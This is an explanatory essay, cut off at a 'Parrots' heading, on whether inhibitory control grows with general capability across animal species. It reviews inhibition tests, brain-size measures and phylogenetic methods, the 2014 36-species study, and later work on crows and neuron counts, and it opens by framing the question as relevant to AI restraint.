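# Does restraint grow with general capability? What studies of inhibition across species show

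## What inhibition tests measure, and three explanations of why species differ

Comparative psychologists study how well animals of different species can stop themselves from acting on a strong impulse. A hungry animal that sees food behind glass tends to reach straight for it, and some species resist doing so far more readily than others. Researchers have looked for this ability in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, and much of their work concerns whether more capable animals show more restraint.

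AI researchers ask the same question about their systems, because developers keep making models more capable and need to know whether restraint comes with capability or has to be added separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a reason not to assume that restraint will come with capability. Animals already exist and differ widely in ability, so researchers can study whether the more capable ones show more restraint.

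### Four terms that the literature mixes up

A prepotent response is the action an animal is strongly inclined to take, by instinct or by habit. Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress that action when another one serves the goal better. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review by Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), gives the example of a stalking wolf, which has to delay its pounce until it is likely to succeed. The simplest form of inhibitory control is motor self-regulation, which means stopping an unproductive movement, such as pushing a paw against glass. Self-control is more demanding because the animal has to give up a smaller reward now for a better one later.

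Researchers have not kept these terms apart. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, called the result a "terminological morass". Psychologists who worked with animals had long used "self-control" to mean choosing a larger, later reward over a smaller, sooner one, but the term came to cover almost any case of an animal not doing something. Beran proposed three conditions for self-control. The animal must know of at least two options and be able to choose either. It must value both and clearly prefer one if all else is equal. The preferred option must also require more waiting or effort.

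Reaching around a transparent tube to get food does not meet that criterion for self-control, because the animal has no option of taking less food sooner. Beran objected for this reason to the best-known study in the field, a 2014 experiment on 36 species titled "The evolution of self-control". In his view, it had measured behavioural inhibition and motor self-regulation instead.

His distinction is worth keeping because an animal might be good at checking a movement and poor at waiting, so we could infer little about one ability from evidence about the other. He also classes self-control as an advanced form of inhibition, which fits less well with his acknowledgment that self-control sometimes takes more activity, as when a person stays at work for extra pay instead of going home.

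*Motor self-regulation in goats* still treats "inhibitory control" and "self-control" as two names for one phenomenon, despite Beran's distinction. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) first equate self-control with the capacity to inhibit prepotent responses in general. A few lines later, they draw a distinction close to Beran's between motor inhibition, where the reward is visible, and strategic inhibition, where the animal passes up a reward it can see for a future one it can only imagine. They sometimes use "self-control" to mean strategic inhibition and sometimes to mean both.

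None of these terms distinguishes an animal that holds back to get what it wants from one that holds back because others have set a limit. Restraint, as a general word for not taking an available action, covers both, but the tests almost always measure the first, since the animal that holds back gets the food. Loyant and colleagues found that only about 4% of the tests they reviewed included a social partner whose presence gave the animal a reason to hold back. In one, dogs had to leave forbidden food alone, whether or not their owner was watching. Even results of this kind are hard to interpret, because a low-ranking monkey that waits for a dominant one to leave before eating may be respecting a rule of rank or only avoiding a bite.

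### The tests

Loyant and colleagues reviewed 143 papers published between 2000 and 2023, containing 182 tests. In 61% of the tests, the animal had to withhold a movement.

The cylinder task is the most common, at 31% of the total. The experimenter usually starts by letting the animal learn to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube, then switches to a transparent one. The animal can now see the food and is tempted to reach straight for it, hitting the wall. The correct response is still to go in by an end, and the animal's score is the percentage of trials in which it does so without first bumping the wall. The design comes from work on human infants, who at six to eleven months find it very hard not to reach directly for a toy behind a clear barrier.

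In the detour fence task (18%), food lies behind a V-shaped or U-shaped fence or a clear wall, and the animal is tempted to press forward against the barrier. To succeed, it has to move its whole body around the barrier, which often means moving away from the food first. Experimenters commonly score the percentage of successful detours, or of trials in which the animal never touches the barrier.

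The swing door test is harder than the cylinder test. Amici, Aureli and Call (2008), in *Fission-Fusion Dynamics, Behavioral Flexibility, and Inhibitory Control in Primates*, gave it to seven primate species as one of five tests. A clear panel has two holes, each covered by a transparent door that swings inward, and food sits on a ledge behind one of them. Pushing that door, the obvious move, knocks the food backwards out of reach. The animal has to open the other door and reach across from behind. Its score was the percentage of successes in ten trials. Across the studies that Loyant and colleagues collected, great apes succeeded about 24% of the time on the swing door, while their scores on the cylinder were nearly perfect. How restrained a species looks therefore depends a good deal on the test used, and a test that nearly every animal passes, or nearly every animal fails, cannot be used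 to rank species.

Two of the tests use hidden food. In Amici and colleagues' version of the A-not-B task, the animal faces three cups in a row and finds food under the same outer cup, A, three times. On the fourth trial, the experimenter puts the food under A again, then immediately moves it to the other outer cup, B, while the animal watches. The animal has to choose B despite the temptation to go back to A.

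The middle cup task also has three cups. Food goes under the two outer ones, and the animal takes the first piece. The temptation is to try the empty cup right beside the one that has just paid off, when the correct choice is to skip it for the far cup. (Loyant and colleagues describe the temptation a little differently, as reaching for the cup closest to the animal.)

An animal with no lapse of inhibition can still fail either of these tests because it forgot where the food was. Amici and colleagues therefore divided the percentage correct in test trials by the percentage correct in control trials that needed memory but no inhibition. An animal that was right in 60% of test trials and 80% of control trials would score 75. An animal can also choose correctly by guessing. Dunbar and Shultz set chance on the A-not-B task at one in three or one in two, depending on whether the neutral middle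 cup counts as an option.

Reversal learning (20%) takes longer. The animal first learns which of two stimuli leads to food, say a blue card rather than a yellow one. Once it chooses correctly often enough to meet a preset criterion, the experimenter switches the rule. Yellow is now correct, but the animal is still tempted to choose blue. The score is usually the number of errors or trials before the animal meets the criterion again, and a lower score is better. Because the score depends on both dropping an old response and learning a new one, a quick learner may look restrained. Loyant and colleagues regard A-not-B as a simplified version of this test.

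In a go/no-go task (7%), the animal learns to respond to a frequent signal, for instance by touching a screen, and to do nothing when a different, rare signal appears. Responding becomes a habit because the "go" signal is so frequent, and the errors that matter are responses to the rare signal. The test needs long training, which is probably why few researchers use it outside the laboratory species. In the related stop task, the signal to stop comes after the animal has begun to move, so it has to cancel the movement.

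Delay choice is the only test described here that meets Beran's definition of self-control. The animal chooses between a small amount of food now and a larger amount after a wait. The small amount is the tempting choice, but calling the larger one "correct" is a convention, since a hungry animal may have good reason not to wait. Amici and colleagues kept the delay constant within a session and adjusted it between sessions according to the animal's choices, until the animal valued the two options about equally. They considered the result stable when the average delay over the last five sessions was within 10% of the average over the previous five, and the last five delays all fell within a range of 30 seconds. The average over those last five sessions, in seconds, is the indifference point. A higher value means that the animal will wait longer for the same gain.

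The tests are scored as percentages, counts of errors or lengths of time, and the temptations range from a reflexive grab to a habit built up over hundreds of trials. Researchers separately dispute whether one ability underlies performance on all the tests, relying mostly on comparisons between individuals of the same species.

### Absolute and relative brain size

General capability is hard to measure in animals, so most comparisons use the brain as a stand-in. Absolute brain size is the brain's total mass or its volume, which is usually estimated from the space inside the skull. A long-standing objection to this measure is that larger animals have larger brains, which, as *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals* notes, do not necessarily do more. A cow's brain, for example, weighs about 445 grams, more than a chimpanzee's at about 382 grams.

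Relative brain size is meant to account for differences in body size. Researchers plot the logarithm of brain size against the logarithm of body mass for many species and fit a straight line. A species' residual, its vertical distance from the line, measures how much larger or smaller its brain is than expected for its body mass.

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, expresses the same idea as a ratio. Harry Jerison, who devised it, used a fixed line for mammals, with both masses in grams:

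EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^0.67)

An EQ of 1 means the brain is the expected size. The logarithm of a species' EQ is its residual from Jerison's line, because taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference.

*Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig* lists a chimpanzee brain of 382 grams and a body of 46 kilograms. Raising 46,000 grams to the power 0.67 gives about 1,331, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 160 grams. The EQ is the actual mass divided by the expected mass, 382 / 160, or about 2.4. The published figure is 2.48, which the formula gives if the exponent is exactly two thirds. The 550-kilogram cow has a published EQ of 0.55.

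Capuchins are small South American monkeys known for using tools. *Comparative anatomy of the encephalon of new world primates* (De Abreu, Tavares and colleagues, 2021) gives a capuchin brain mass of 71 grams, less than a fifth of the chimpanzee's. If the animal weighs 3 kilograms, a round figure within the normal adult range, then 3,000^0.67 is about 214, the expected brain mass is 25.6 grams, and the EQ is about 2.8. The capuchin therefore has a higher EQ than the chimpanzee, despite its much smaller brain.

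That second ranking could change with the capuchin's body weight, though. With the same brain, a capuchin of about 3.7 kilograms would only equal the chimpanzee, and a heavier one would rank below it. De Abreu and colleagues list EQs of 2.2 to 4.3 for capuchins and 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees, so the ranges overlap. The gorilla differs more clearly from the capuchin. Its brain weighs 430 to 570 grams, at least six times as much as the capuchin's, but its EQ is only 1.5 to 1.8.

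Brain measurements vary too. *Evolution of primate vocal repertoires* reports a chimpanzee brain volume of 394 cubic centimetres from one set of compilations and 356 from another, a gap of about a tenth, which carries over in full to the EQ. The EQ also depends on the choice of line. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* fitted a new line to squirrels and their relatives and got an exponent of 0.57, compared with Jerison's 0.67. Refitting the line can therefore change a species' relative brain size even if its brain and body stay the same.

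The main argument for EQ is that it ranks humans highest, at 7 or 8. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives the African elephant an EQ of 1.3, although its brain is three to four times as heavy as a human's. But EQ does not always match cognitive ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that capuchins and gorillas rank in opposite orders on the two. Neither EQ nor absolute brain size is a direct measure of capability, and a study that reports only one doesn't show what result the other would have given.

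### Why related species are not separate data points

Suppose a researcher tests thirty species and finds that those with larger brains score higher. If ten of the thirty are apes and monkeys that inherited both large brains and the ability to score well from one ancestor, they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The two traits may have arisen together once, by coincidence, and then been passed down. An ordinary regression treats every species as independent and so overstates the strength of the evidence.

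One remedy is to compare matched pairs. Amici and colleagues picked three pairs whose branches do not overlap on the family tree: chimpanzees and bonobos against gorillas, orangutans against macaques, and spider monkeys against capuchins. The difference within each pair arose independently of the differences within the other two. But the sample is small, because five tests on three pairs still give only three evolutionary contrasts.

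Phylogenetic regression keeps all the species but changes the assumption about errors. As in an ordinary regression, each species' score is a constant, plus a slope times its brain size, plus an error. But the model assumes that the errors of two species are correlated in proportion to their shared history, measured along the tree from the root to the point where their lineages split. Close relatives should therefore tend to fall on the same side of the regression line. The method gives less weight to evidence from one species that repeats evidence from a close relative.

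For example, suppose three species descend from a common ancestor that lived ten million years ago, and two of them split only two million years ago. Those two share eight of the ten million years of history, so the expected correlation between their errors in the model is 0.8. In an estimate of the average, the pair then counts as about 1.1 independent species instead of 2.

The strength of the correction depends on lambda, which multiplies all the expected correlations and normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the correlations stay as the tree implies, which fits a trait that drifts at random along the branches. At 0, they vanish and the method becomes an ordinary regression. At 0.5, the two close relatives correlate at 0.4 and count for about 1.4 species. Researchers can fix lambda or estimate it by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed data most probable. *Multiple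 Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* tried lambda at 0, at 1 and estimated, and reported whichever model did best.

Dunbar and Shultz leave out the phylogenetic correction because earlier analyses of the same data found that phylogeny made no difference, and because traits such as group size and diet follow the primate family tree only weakly. The first reason is better. Lambda has to capture the resemblance between relatives in the errors that remain after accounting for the predictor, and relatives can have similar errors even when they differ on the predictor.

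A correlation between brain size and performance on inhibition tests does not establish that brain size is the cause, whatever the value of lambda. Primates with big brains also tend to have big bodies and long lives, and a phylogenetic regression on brain size alone cannot show which of these traits matters.

### Three explanations

The brain-size hypothesis holds that species with larger brains have better inhibition. In Loyant and colleagues' version, brains that are larger in absolute terms have more neurons, which allow for new functional areas, some of which serve inhibition. This version predicts that scores rise with absolute brain size across species, whatever their diet or social life. A variant holds that brain size relative to body size matters more, so residuals or EQ should predict scores better than absolute size does.

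Body size could also explain species differences in delay choice. Small animals burn energy faster and die younger, so they lose more by waiting, and larger species should wait longer for that reason alone. Beran calls this the body-size hypothesis. Because body and brain size increase together, both hypotheses predict a link between absolute brain size and waiting.

According to the social hypothesis, living with others demands restraint. An animal in a group has to hold back from food or mates when a dominant animal is near, and from attacking a rival that has allies. The simplest prediction is that species in larger groups show better inhibition. Amici and colleagues proposed a more specific prediction based on fission-fusion, in which groups often split up and merge again with different members, as those of chimpanzees and spider monkeys do. An animal's companions change often in such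 a group, so a response that was right yesterday may be wrong today. Fission-fusion species should therefore show better inhibition than species in cohesive groups, even when the fission-fusion species are not closely related to one another. Amici and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, if animals that already had good inhibition were the ones able to form such loose societies.

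Dunbar and Shultz trace the need for restraint to keeping a group together. A monkey in a stable troop has to stop feeding when the others want to rest, and get up when they want to move, or it will lose them. This gets harder with more animals and longer daily travel, so strategic inhibition should increase with both. They expect plain motor inhibition to be widespread among animals, as part of ordinary learning.

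The ecological hypothesis is that species differ in inhibition because they face different demands in finding food. On this view, an animal eats better if it can leave a poor patch for a richer one further away, or give up a familiar way of feeding to try a new one. The hypothesis predicts higher scores in species that range over larger areas, have broader diets or eat more fruit, which is patchier and less predictable than leaves.

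Telling the social and ecological explanations apart depends on which measurements a researcher counts as social and which as ecological. Dunbar and Shultz count home range size as ecological, because it determines which food patches an animal can choose from, but they count daily travel distance as social, because a larger group has to visit more patches to feed everyone. Someone who saw long daily travel as a sign of scattered food could take the same correlation as support for the ecological explanation.

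The brain-size hypothesis concerns the mechanism that makes inhibition possible, while the other two concern the pressures that would have favoured it, so it could be true together with either. The explanations still predict different results for particular species. Gorillas have larger brains than chimpanzees, live in more cohesive groups and eat more leaves. Absolute brain size predicts more inhibition in gorillas, while relative brain size, fission-fusion and diet all predict more in chimpanzees. Between gorillas and capuchins, absolute brain size again predicts more inhibition in gorillas, while relative brain size and a fruit diet predict more in capuchins. Fission-fusion predicts no difference, because both live in cohesive groups.

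## The 36-species experiment of 2014

Before 2014, most researchers who compared cognition across species tested only a few at a time, often with a task of their own design. If a lemur did worse than a monkey in separate experiments, the cause might have been a difference between the species or between the apparatuses. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species and used the scores to compare the brain-size, social and ecological explanations.

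The animals ranged from Mongolian gerbils to Asian elephants. Of the 36 species, 23 were primates, 6 were other mammals and 7 were birds. As Yong reported in *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* (2014), 58 scientists from 25 institutes took part. They planned the work at three workshops and shared written instructions and films of the tests on a public wiki, so that teams working with parrots and gorillas could follow the same steps.

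### How the team ran the two tests

The researchers gave the cylinder task to 439 animals from 32 species. They sized the tube for each species so that an animal could put in an arm, a head or a beak but not its whole body. Each animal first practised on an opaque tube until it had gone straight to an open end in four of five consecutive trials. It then had ten trials with the transparent tube. An animal that failed a trial could still go round to the end and eat the food, so it lost only a little time and effort.

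Researchers tested 344 animals from 27 species on the A-not-B task, following Amici and colleagues' procedure with three containers. To reach the test, an animal had to find the food in container A three times in a row, and if it made a mistake, it had to start a new session. It then got a single test trial, in which the experimenter moved the food from A to B. A species' score was the percentage of its animals that searched B first. Amici and colleagues had also run control trials to check the animals' memory, but a session in the 2014 experiment contained only the three practice trials and the test.

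In the A-not-B task, the animal has to give up the response that worked in the practice trials, while in the cylinder task it has to keep using that response even though the sight of the food now tempts it to do something else. In both tasks, holding back serves the animal's own goal.

Twenty-three species took both tests, and those that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The correlation was 0.53 after allowing for common descent, so the two sets of scores share about 28% of their variation. MacLean and colleagues wrote that the tasks measured "complementary but not identical abilities", and they averaged each species' two scores into a composite. A correlation across species doesn't show whether the individuals that pass one test also pass the other. MacLean (2017) later made this easier for other researchers to check by releasing *MacLean et al. PNAS 2014 Self-Control Data*,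 which gives the results for each animal.

The procedure varied a little between species. Zebra finches needed only three correct practice trials out of four on the cylinder, and had nine test trials instead of ten. Lemurs, dogs and pigeons practised finding food in all three containers before the A-not-B task began. The team excluded the rhesus macaques' A-not-B results because the experimenter had not handled every container while hiding the food.

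MacLean and colleagues checked in several ways whether such differences mattered. The number of practice trials did not predict test performance. For six species, different research groups tested two separate populations. Scores from the two populations correlated closely, at 0.95 on the cylinder task (five species) and 0.87 on the A-not-B task (six species). These are very few species, but the agreement suggests that the scores depended more on the species than on who ran the test.

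### Absolute brain size, relative brain size and body mass

The team compared the two versions of the brain-size hypothesis. They called the absolute version the cortical reorganisation hypothesis, because larger brains are also organised differently, and the relative version the encephalisation hypothesis. They measured absolute size as the logarithm of endocranial volume, and relative size as each species' residual from a phylogenetic regression of brain volume on body mass. They also tried Jerison's EQ as a measure of relative size.

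Across all species, absolute brain size had an r² (the share of the variation in scores that a predictor accounts for) of 0.43 for the cylinder task and 0.60 for the composite score. Relative brain size, measured as the residual, had an r² of 0.03 for the composite score. Within primates, absolute brain size did about as well as in the full sample, with an r² between 0.55 and 0.68 depending on the test. Relative brain size did better in primates than in the full sample, with an r² of 0.18 to 0.30, but still much worse than absolute size.

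EQ and the residual are both supposed to measure relative brain size, but they produced different results. Across all species, EQ's r² for the composite score was 0.33, eleven times the residual's. Someone who used only EQ would have concluded that relative brain size matters a fair amount. In primates the two measures roughly agreed, and EQ's r² was 0.17. The paper reports a P value of 0.06 for EQ in primates, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

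MacLean and colleagues compared absolute and relative brain size directly using the AICc, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters and a correction for small samples. A lower value is better. If two models have the same number of parameters, the penalties cancel, and a difference of Δ means that the data are e^(Δ/2) times as probable under the better model. The AICc was lower for absolute size than for the residual by 17.85 across all species and by 10.09 in primates, which makes the data about 7,500 and 155 times as probable, respectively, under the absolute-size model.

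Richard Byrne, who studies primate cognition at the University of St Andrews, told Yong that this made sense. If the brain is a kind of on-board computer, he said, its power should depend on the number of components, not on the size of the body carrying it.

Absolute brain size had a much smaller advantage over body mass. Across all species, the AICc difference between the brain-volume and body-mass models was only 0.77, so the data are about 1.5 times as probable under the brain model. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference below 2 is too small to choose between two models. In primates the difference was 3.12, which makes the data about 4.8 times as probable under the brain model and gives it moderate support.

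Brain volume and body mass predict the composite scores almost equally well because relative brain size predicts them so poorly. The logarithm of a species' brain volume is the sum of the value expected for its body mass and a residual, which measures relative brain size. If the residual accounts for only 3% of the variation in scores, nearly all of the 60% credited to brain volume must come from the part that body mass predicts. It is therefore hard to tell, across the full sample, whether scores rise with brain size or with body size. The brain may well be the likelier cause, since a heavy body has no obvious way of helping an animal reach around a tube, but that argument doesn't rest on the data. The evidence from primates is better because relative brain size does predict their scores.

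The scores of particular species are also less orderly than an r² of 0.43 might suggest. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, list the ten best species on the 2014 cylinder task with their brain volumes:

| Species | Correct trials (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100.0 | 368.4 |
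| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95.0 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |

All four great apes scored near the top, as the brain-size hypothesis predicts. But the capuchin did as well as the gorilla with less than a seventh of its brain volume. The coyote beat the wolf by 18 points with a brain a third smaller, and the scrub jay came within a point of the wolf with a brain of about 3 cubic centimetres. Six species scored above 94%, so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. Chimpanzees did better than gorillas, as relative brain size, fission-fusion and diet all predict, but the gap is under six points and close to the maximum score, so it only weakly supports any of these explanations.

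### The elephants

On the A-not-B task, absolute brain size predicted scores with an r² of 0.04 across all species, because the Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score. When MacLean and colleagues reran the analysis without the elephant, r² rose to 0.55.

Researchers need a good reason to drop an awkward species after seeing the result. MacLean and colleagues counted a species as an outlier if its residual, scaled by its expected spread, was greater than 3. They found no outliers in any of their models, so the elephant didn't qualify. This test isn't decisive, because a species whose brain is far larger than all the others can pull the regression line towards itself and end up fairly close to it. The team reported figures with and without the elephant, so readers can see how much depends on that one species.

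*Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (Hope, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason to discount the elephants' 2014 result. Joshua Plotnik worked on both studies. To pass the A-not-B task, an animal has to watch a person move the food. Elephants rely more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight, and earlier experiments had found that they do not follow human pointing. An elephant that searched A may simply not have followed the move. The practice trials would not have caught this, since an animal can pass them by returning to wherever the food was last time. Hope and colleagues gave their own elephants a clear box to reach around, and those elephants did well.

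This explanation is plausible, but it may also apply to other species that scored badly. Many small animals don't habitually watch human hands either. If researchers look for such explanations only when a large-brained species fails, they will overestimate the correlation with brain size.

The elephants did not take the cylinder task, so they have no composite score. The main result, the r² of 0.60, therefore comes from a sample without the species that fits the hypothesis worst. The largest brain in that sample is the gorilla's.

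### Species other than primates

Nearly two thirds of the species were primates, as were 15 of the 23 species with a composite score. As Kabadayi and colleagues note, the 2014 paper cautioned that results from such a sample might not generalise.

When MacLean and colleagues analysed the other species separately, absolute brain size still significantly predicted the cylinder and composite scores, but not A-not-B scores (P = 0.71). The null result is poor evidence that no relationship exists, because it comes from ten species at most, one of them the elephant. Dunbar and Shultz later cited it as confirmation that inhibition correlates with brain size only in anthropoids, the group that contains monkeys and apes. But it concerns only one of the two tests, and the primates in the 2014 analysis included lemurs, which are not anthropoids.

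The positive results outside primates also rest on few species, including only a narrow selection of birds. Kabadayi and colleagues soon found that three species in the crow family, all with brains far smaller than a chimpanzee's, matched the great apes on the cylinder task.

### Failures that may have had other causes

Kabadayi and colleagues chose not to use the A-not-B task in their own study, partly because each animal in the 2014 experiment had only one trial on it, compared with ten on the cylinder task. Inhibition is a matter of degree, and a single trial yields only a pass or a fail.

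With 344 animals in 27 species, the average species had about 13 animals. If half of all the animals in a species would choose correctly, the standard error for a sample of 13 would be the square root of (0.5 × 0.5 / 13), or about 14 percentage points, so the measured score could easily fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. One animal choosing differently would change the score by about 8 points.

Such error makes the ranking of individual species unreliable, but it can't readily explain why species with larger brains scored higher, because random error tends to hide a correlation. The high agreement between separate populations of the same species (0.87) also partly answers the criticism, though it comes from six species.

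The experiment also counted a search of the middle container as a failure, which is a more serious problem. The experimenter put no food there in the three qualifying trials or the test, so those trials gave the animals no habit of searching it. (Lemurs, dogs and pigeons had found food there in earlier practice, but also in the other two containers.) Kabadayi and colleagues therefore argue that an animal that searched it had not failed to suppress a habit. The animal had more likely lost track of the food or was guessing. If animals with larger brains are better at following a moving object, they would make fewer of these errors, and the scores would rise with brain size even if inhibition did not.

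Counting failures of restraint separately from other errors would help. The errors that squirrels and gerbils made, at least, look like failures of restraint. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers tested both species, reports that the animals tended to go back to the container where they had first learned to find the food.

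A different weakness of the cylinder task is that an animal may bump into the tube because it has never encountered a transparent surface. Kabadayi and colleagues obtained the trial-by-trial results for the experiment's seven bird species. Four of them, the zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange-winged amazons, improved significantly over the ten trials. These birds may have been learning what clear plastic is, in which case their early failures are weak evidence of poor inhibition. It is not known whether the mammals also improved. If small-brained species in general had less experience of transparent objects, the correlation with brain size would be partly due to that difference in experience.

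MacLean and colleagues had checked for a different kind of experience, participation in earlier research. They compared species whose tested population had taken part in more than five cognitive studies with species whose population had taken part in five or fewer. The two groups did not differ significantly in composite score, and the division accounted for only 4% of the variation. This suggests that general familiarity with experiments had little effect, but an animal can take part in many studies without seeing a clear tube, or live beside a window and take part in none. Byrne trusted the results because he thought tasks this simple were unlikely to depend much on prior experience, but the four bird species are evidence against that.

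### Diet and group size

The team tested the social and ecological explanations only in primates, because field data on the other species were too patchy. They measured social life by average group size. They measured ecology mainly by the share of fruit in the diet and by dietary breadth, the variety of foods that field researchers have reported a species eating.

Dietary breadth had an r² of 0.68. Group size had an r² near zero, and the share of fruit in the diet did not predict the scores either. Neither test nor the composite was associated with home range size, the distance travelled in a day, how easily a species can defend its range, or whether it lives mainly in trees or on the ground. With seven predictors, one might correlate strongly with the scores by chance, but 0.68 is too high for that to be a likely explanation.

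Dietary breadth and absolute brain size together accounted for 82% of the variation in the primates' scores. Brain size alone accounted for at least 55%, but the two factors overlap a great deal because primates with varied diets also tend to have larger brains. The regression cannot show whether a varied diet favoured better inhibition, which then required a larger brain, or whether animals that already had large brains could eat more kinds of food.

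The result for group size surprised MacLean, who told Yong that the social explanation was "such a popular hypothesis but we found no evidence for it". Robin Dunbar, the Oxford psychologist best known for that hypothesis, called the conclusions "misguided and naive". He argued that the tests were only foraging tasks, so a correlation with diet was to be expected, and that they did not measure the kind of self-control that matters in an animal's social life. He also objected to the use of total brain size, because scanning studies in humans and monkeys had linked social skills and group size to particular brain regions. However, he welcomed the attempt to test so many species on the same task.

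Dunbar's first objection is reasonable. The paper's own examples of why animals need self-control include not feeding or mating in view of a higher-ranking animal, but neither test involved another animal. A null result for group size on two solitary food puzzles is therefore weak evidence about restraint towards others. MacLean partly agreed, telling Yong that group size might matter more on tests of social learning. The 2014 paper also cites his team's earlier work on lemurs, in which group size predicted social cognition but not nonsocial cognition. But if the tests only measure foraging, Dunbar cannot use them to support the social hypothesis either.

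His objection to total brain size is less damaging. Total volume includes regions that aren't relevant, so it should usually predict scores less well than a measure of the relevant regions alone. Any account of restraint still has to explain why total volume predicted scores so well, whichever regions are responsible for restraint.

### The link with general capability

The study also had a more direct measure of capability than brain size. Other researchers had searched the literature for reports of primates using tools, inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. They corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied, because well-studied species will have more reports of every behaviour. The deception counts came from earlier work by Byrne and a colleague.

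Species with many reports of one kind tend to have many of the others. MacLean and colleagues summarised the five counts with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. This gives each species a single score, which earlier researchers had called a factor of general intelligence, or g, by analogy with the factor behind human IQ tests. In a phylogenetic regression, g had an r² of 0.59 with the composite score from the two inhibition tests, so primates that do many clever things in the wild also tended to do better on those tests.

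The team then repeated the analysis with the composite inhibition score as a sixth measure. One component accounted for 78% of the variation in all six. If all six contributed equally, each would have a weight of 0.41 (one divided by the square root of six). The inhibition score had a weight of 0.39, and the other five ranged from 0.39 to 0.42. In these data, inhibition looks like part of the same general ability as the other measures.

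This is the study's best evidence that restraint increases with capability, since it does not depend on brain size. However, it covers only primates, and the field counts may be biased even after correcting for the number of studies, because observers may watch more closely for tool use or deception in apes, where they expect to find it. The g score and the inhibition score may also share a cause. A varied diet, for example, would give a species more occasion to invent feeding techniques and more practice at giving up familiar ones.

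The correlation might also have a simpler explanation. An animal that understands that a clear wall is solid, or that keeps track of food as it moves, will pass these tests more easily regardless of how well it can inhibit its impulses. The correlation would then be between two measures of problem-solving, one from the wild and one from the laboratory. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give each species a matching task that requires the same understanding but offers no temptation, then check whether the test scores still correlate with g after subtracting the scores on the matching task.

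## The same tests given to crows, small birds, reptiles, fish and elephants

The 2014 experiment covered seven bird species and no reptiles or fish, so it left open whether absolute brain size predicts inhibition outside the mammals. Crows are a hard case for this idea because their brains are much smaller than an ape's, yet they do about as well as apes on many tests of memory and reasoning. If absolute size predicts inhibition, crows should keep bumping into the transparent tube.

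### Crows

Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, following the 2014 procedure. The ravens made no mistakes in their fifty trials. The jackdaws were right 97% of the time and the New Caledonian crows 92%, compared with 100% for chimpanzees and 94.4% for gorillas in 2014. Brain volume is 14.5 cubic centimetres in ravens, 7.3 in New Caledonian crows and 5.2 in jackdaws. A chimpanzee's brain has about 25 times the volume of a raven's, and a gorilla's has 94 times the volume of a jackdaw's.

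Five ravens is a small sample, but *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* also found that crows did well on the cylinder and chickens poorly. Crows and apes both scored close to the maximum, so crows might still do better or worse than apes on a harder test such as the swing door.

Kabadayi and colleagues pooled their results with those of the seven bird species from 2014 and fitted one model with absolute brain volume and another with relative brain volume. Both measures still predicted the birds' scores, but the absolute model's AIC (the AICc without its correction for small samples) was 29 points lower. That difference would make the data about two million times as probable under the absolute model, but the ratio deserves little trust because the comparison includes only ten species, five of them from the crow family. Much of the correlation may come from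 a single difference between crows and other birds, which may have evolved just once.

In *Bird brains*, a commentary on the crow study, Chappell (2016) concluded that absolute brain size influences performance within a group of related species but cannot explain differences between groups. On a graph of score against brain volume, mammals and birds would lie along separate rising lines, with the birds' line far to the left. Birds seem to score higher than mammals for a given brain volume, and a jackdaw, with its much smaller brain, can match a gorilla.

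### Counting neurons

One possible reason is that birds pack more neurons into the same space. Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) by isotropic fractionation, in which researchers turn brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and count the neurons' nuclei in samples of it. According to Chappell, these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them were in the forebrain. She suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly led to small, densely packed neurons.

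Birds also differ a lot from one another. Boehly (2025), in *The evolution of executive functions in Archosauria*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University on crocodilians and birds, lists published counts for the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which includes the cortex in mammals:

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in the telencephalon (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Emu | 21.8 | 472 |
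| Common raven | 14.1 | 1,355 |
| Nile crocodile | 5.8 | 30 |
| Red junglefowl (wild ancestor of the chicken) | 2.8 | 74 |
| African collared dove | 1.1 | 48 |

The raven has almost three times as many of these neurons as the emu, in a brain about two thirds as heavy. Ranking these species by brain mass would put the emu first, and would put the crocodile ahead of the junglefowl even though the junglefowl has more of these neurons.

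*Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (Santacà, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the 2014 cylinder scores together with those of the three crows. She found that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the pallium, the corresponding part of a bird's brain, predicted the scores better than brain volume did. Because some small-brained birds were already known to have scored very well, a better test would be to pick new species by their neuron counts, predict their scores and then run the experiment.

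### Parrots

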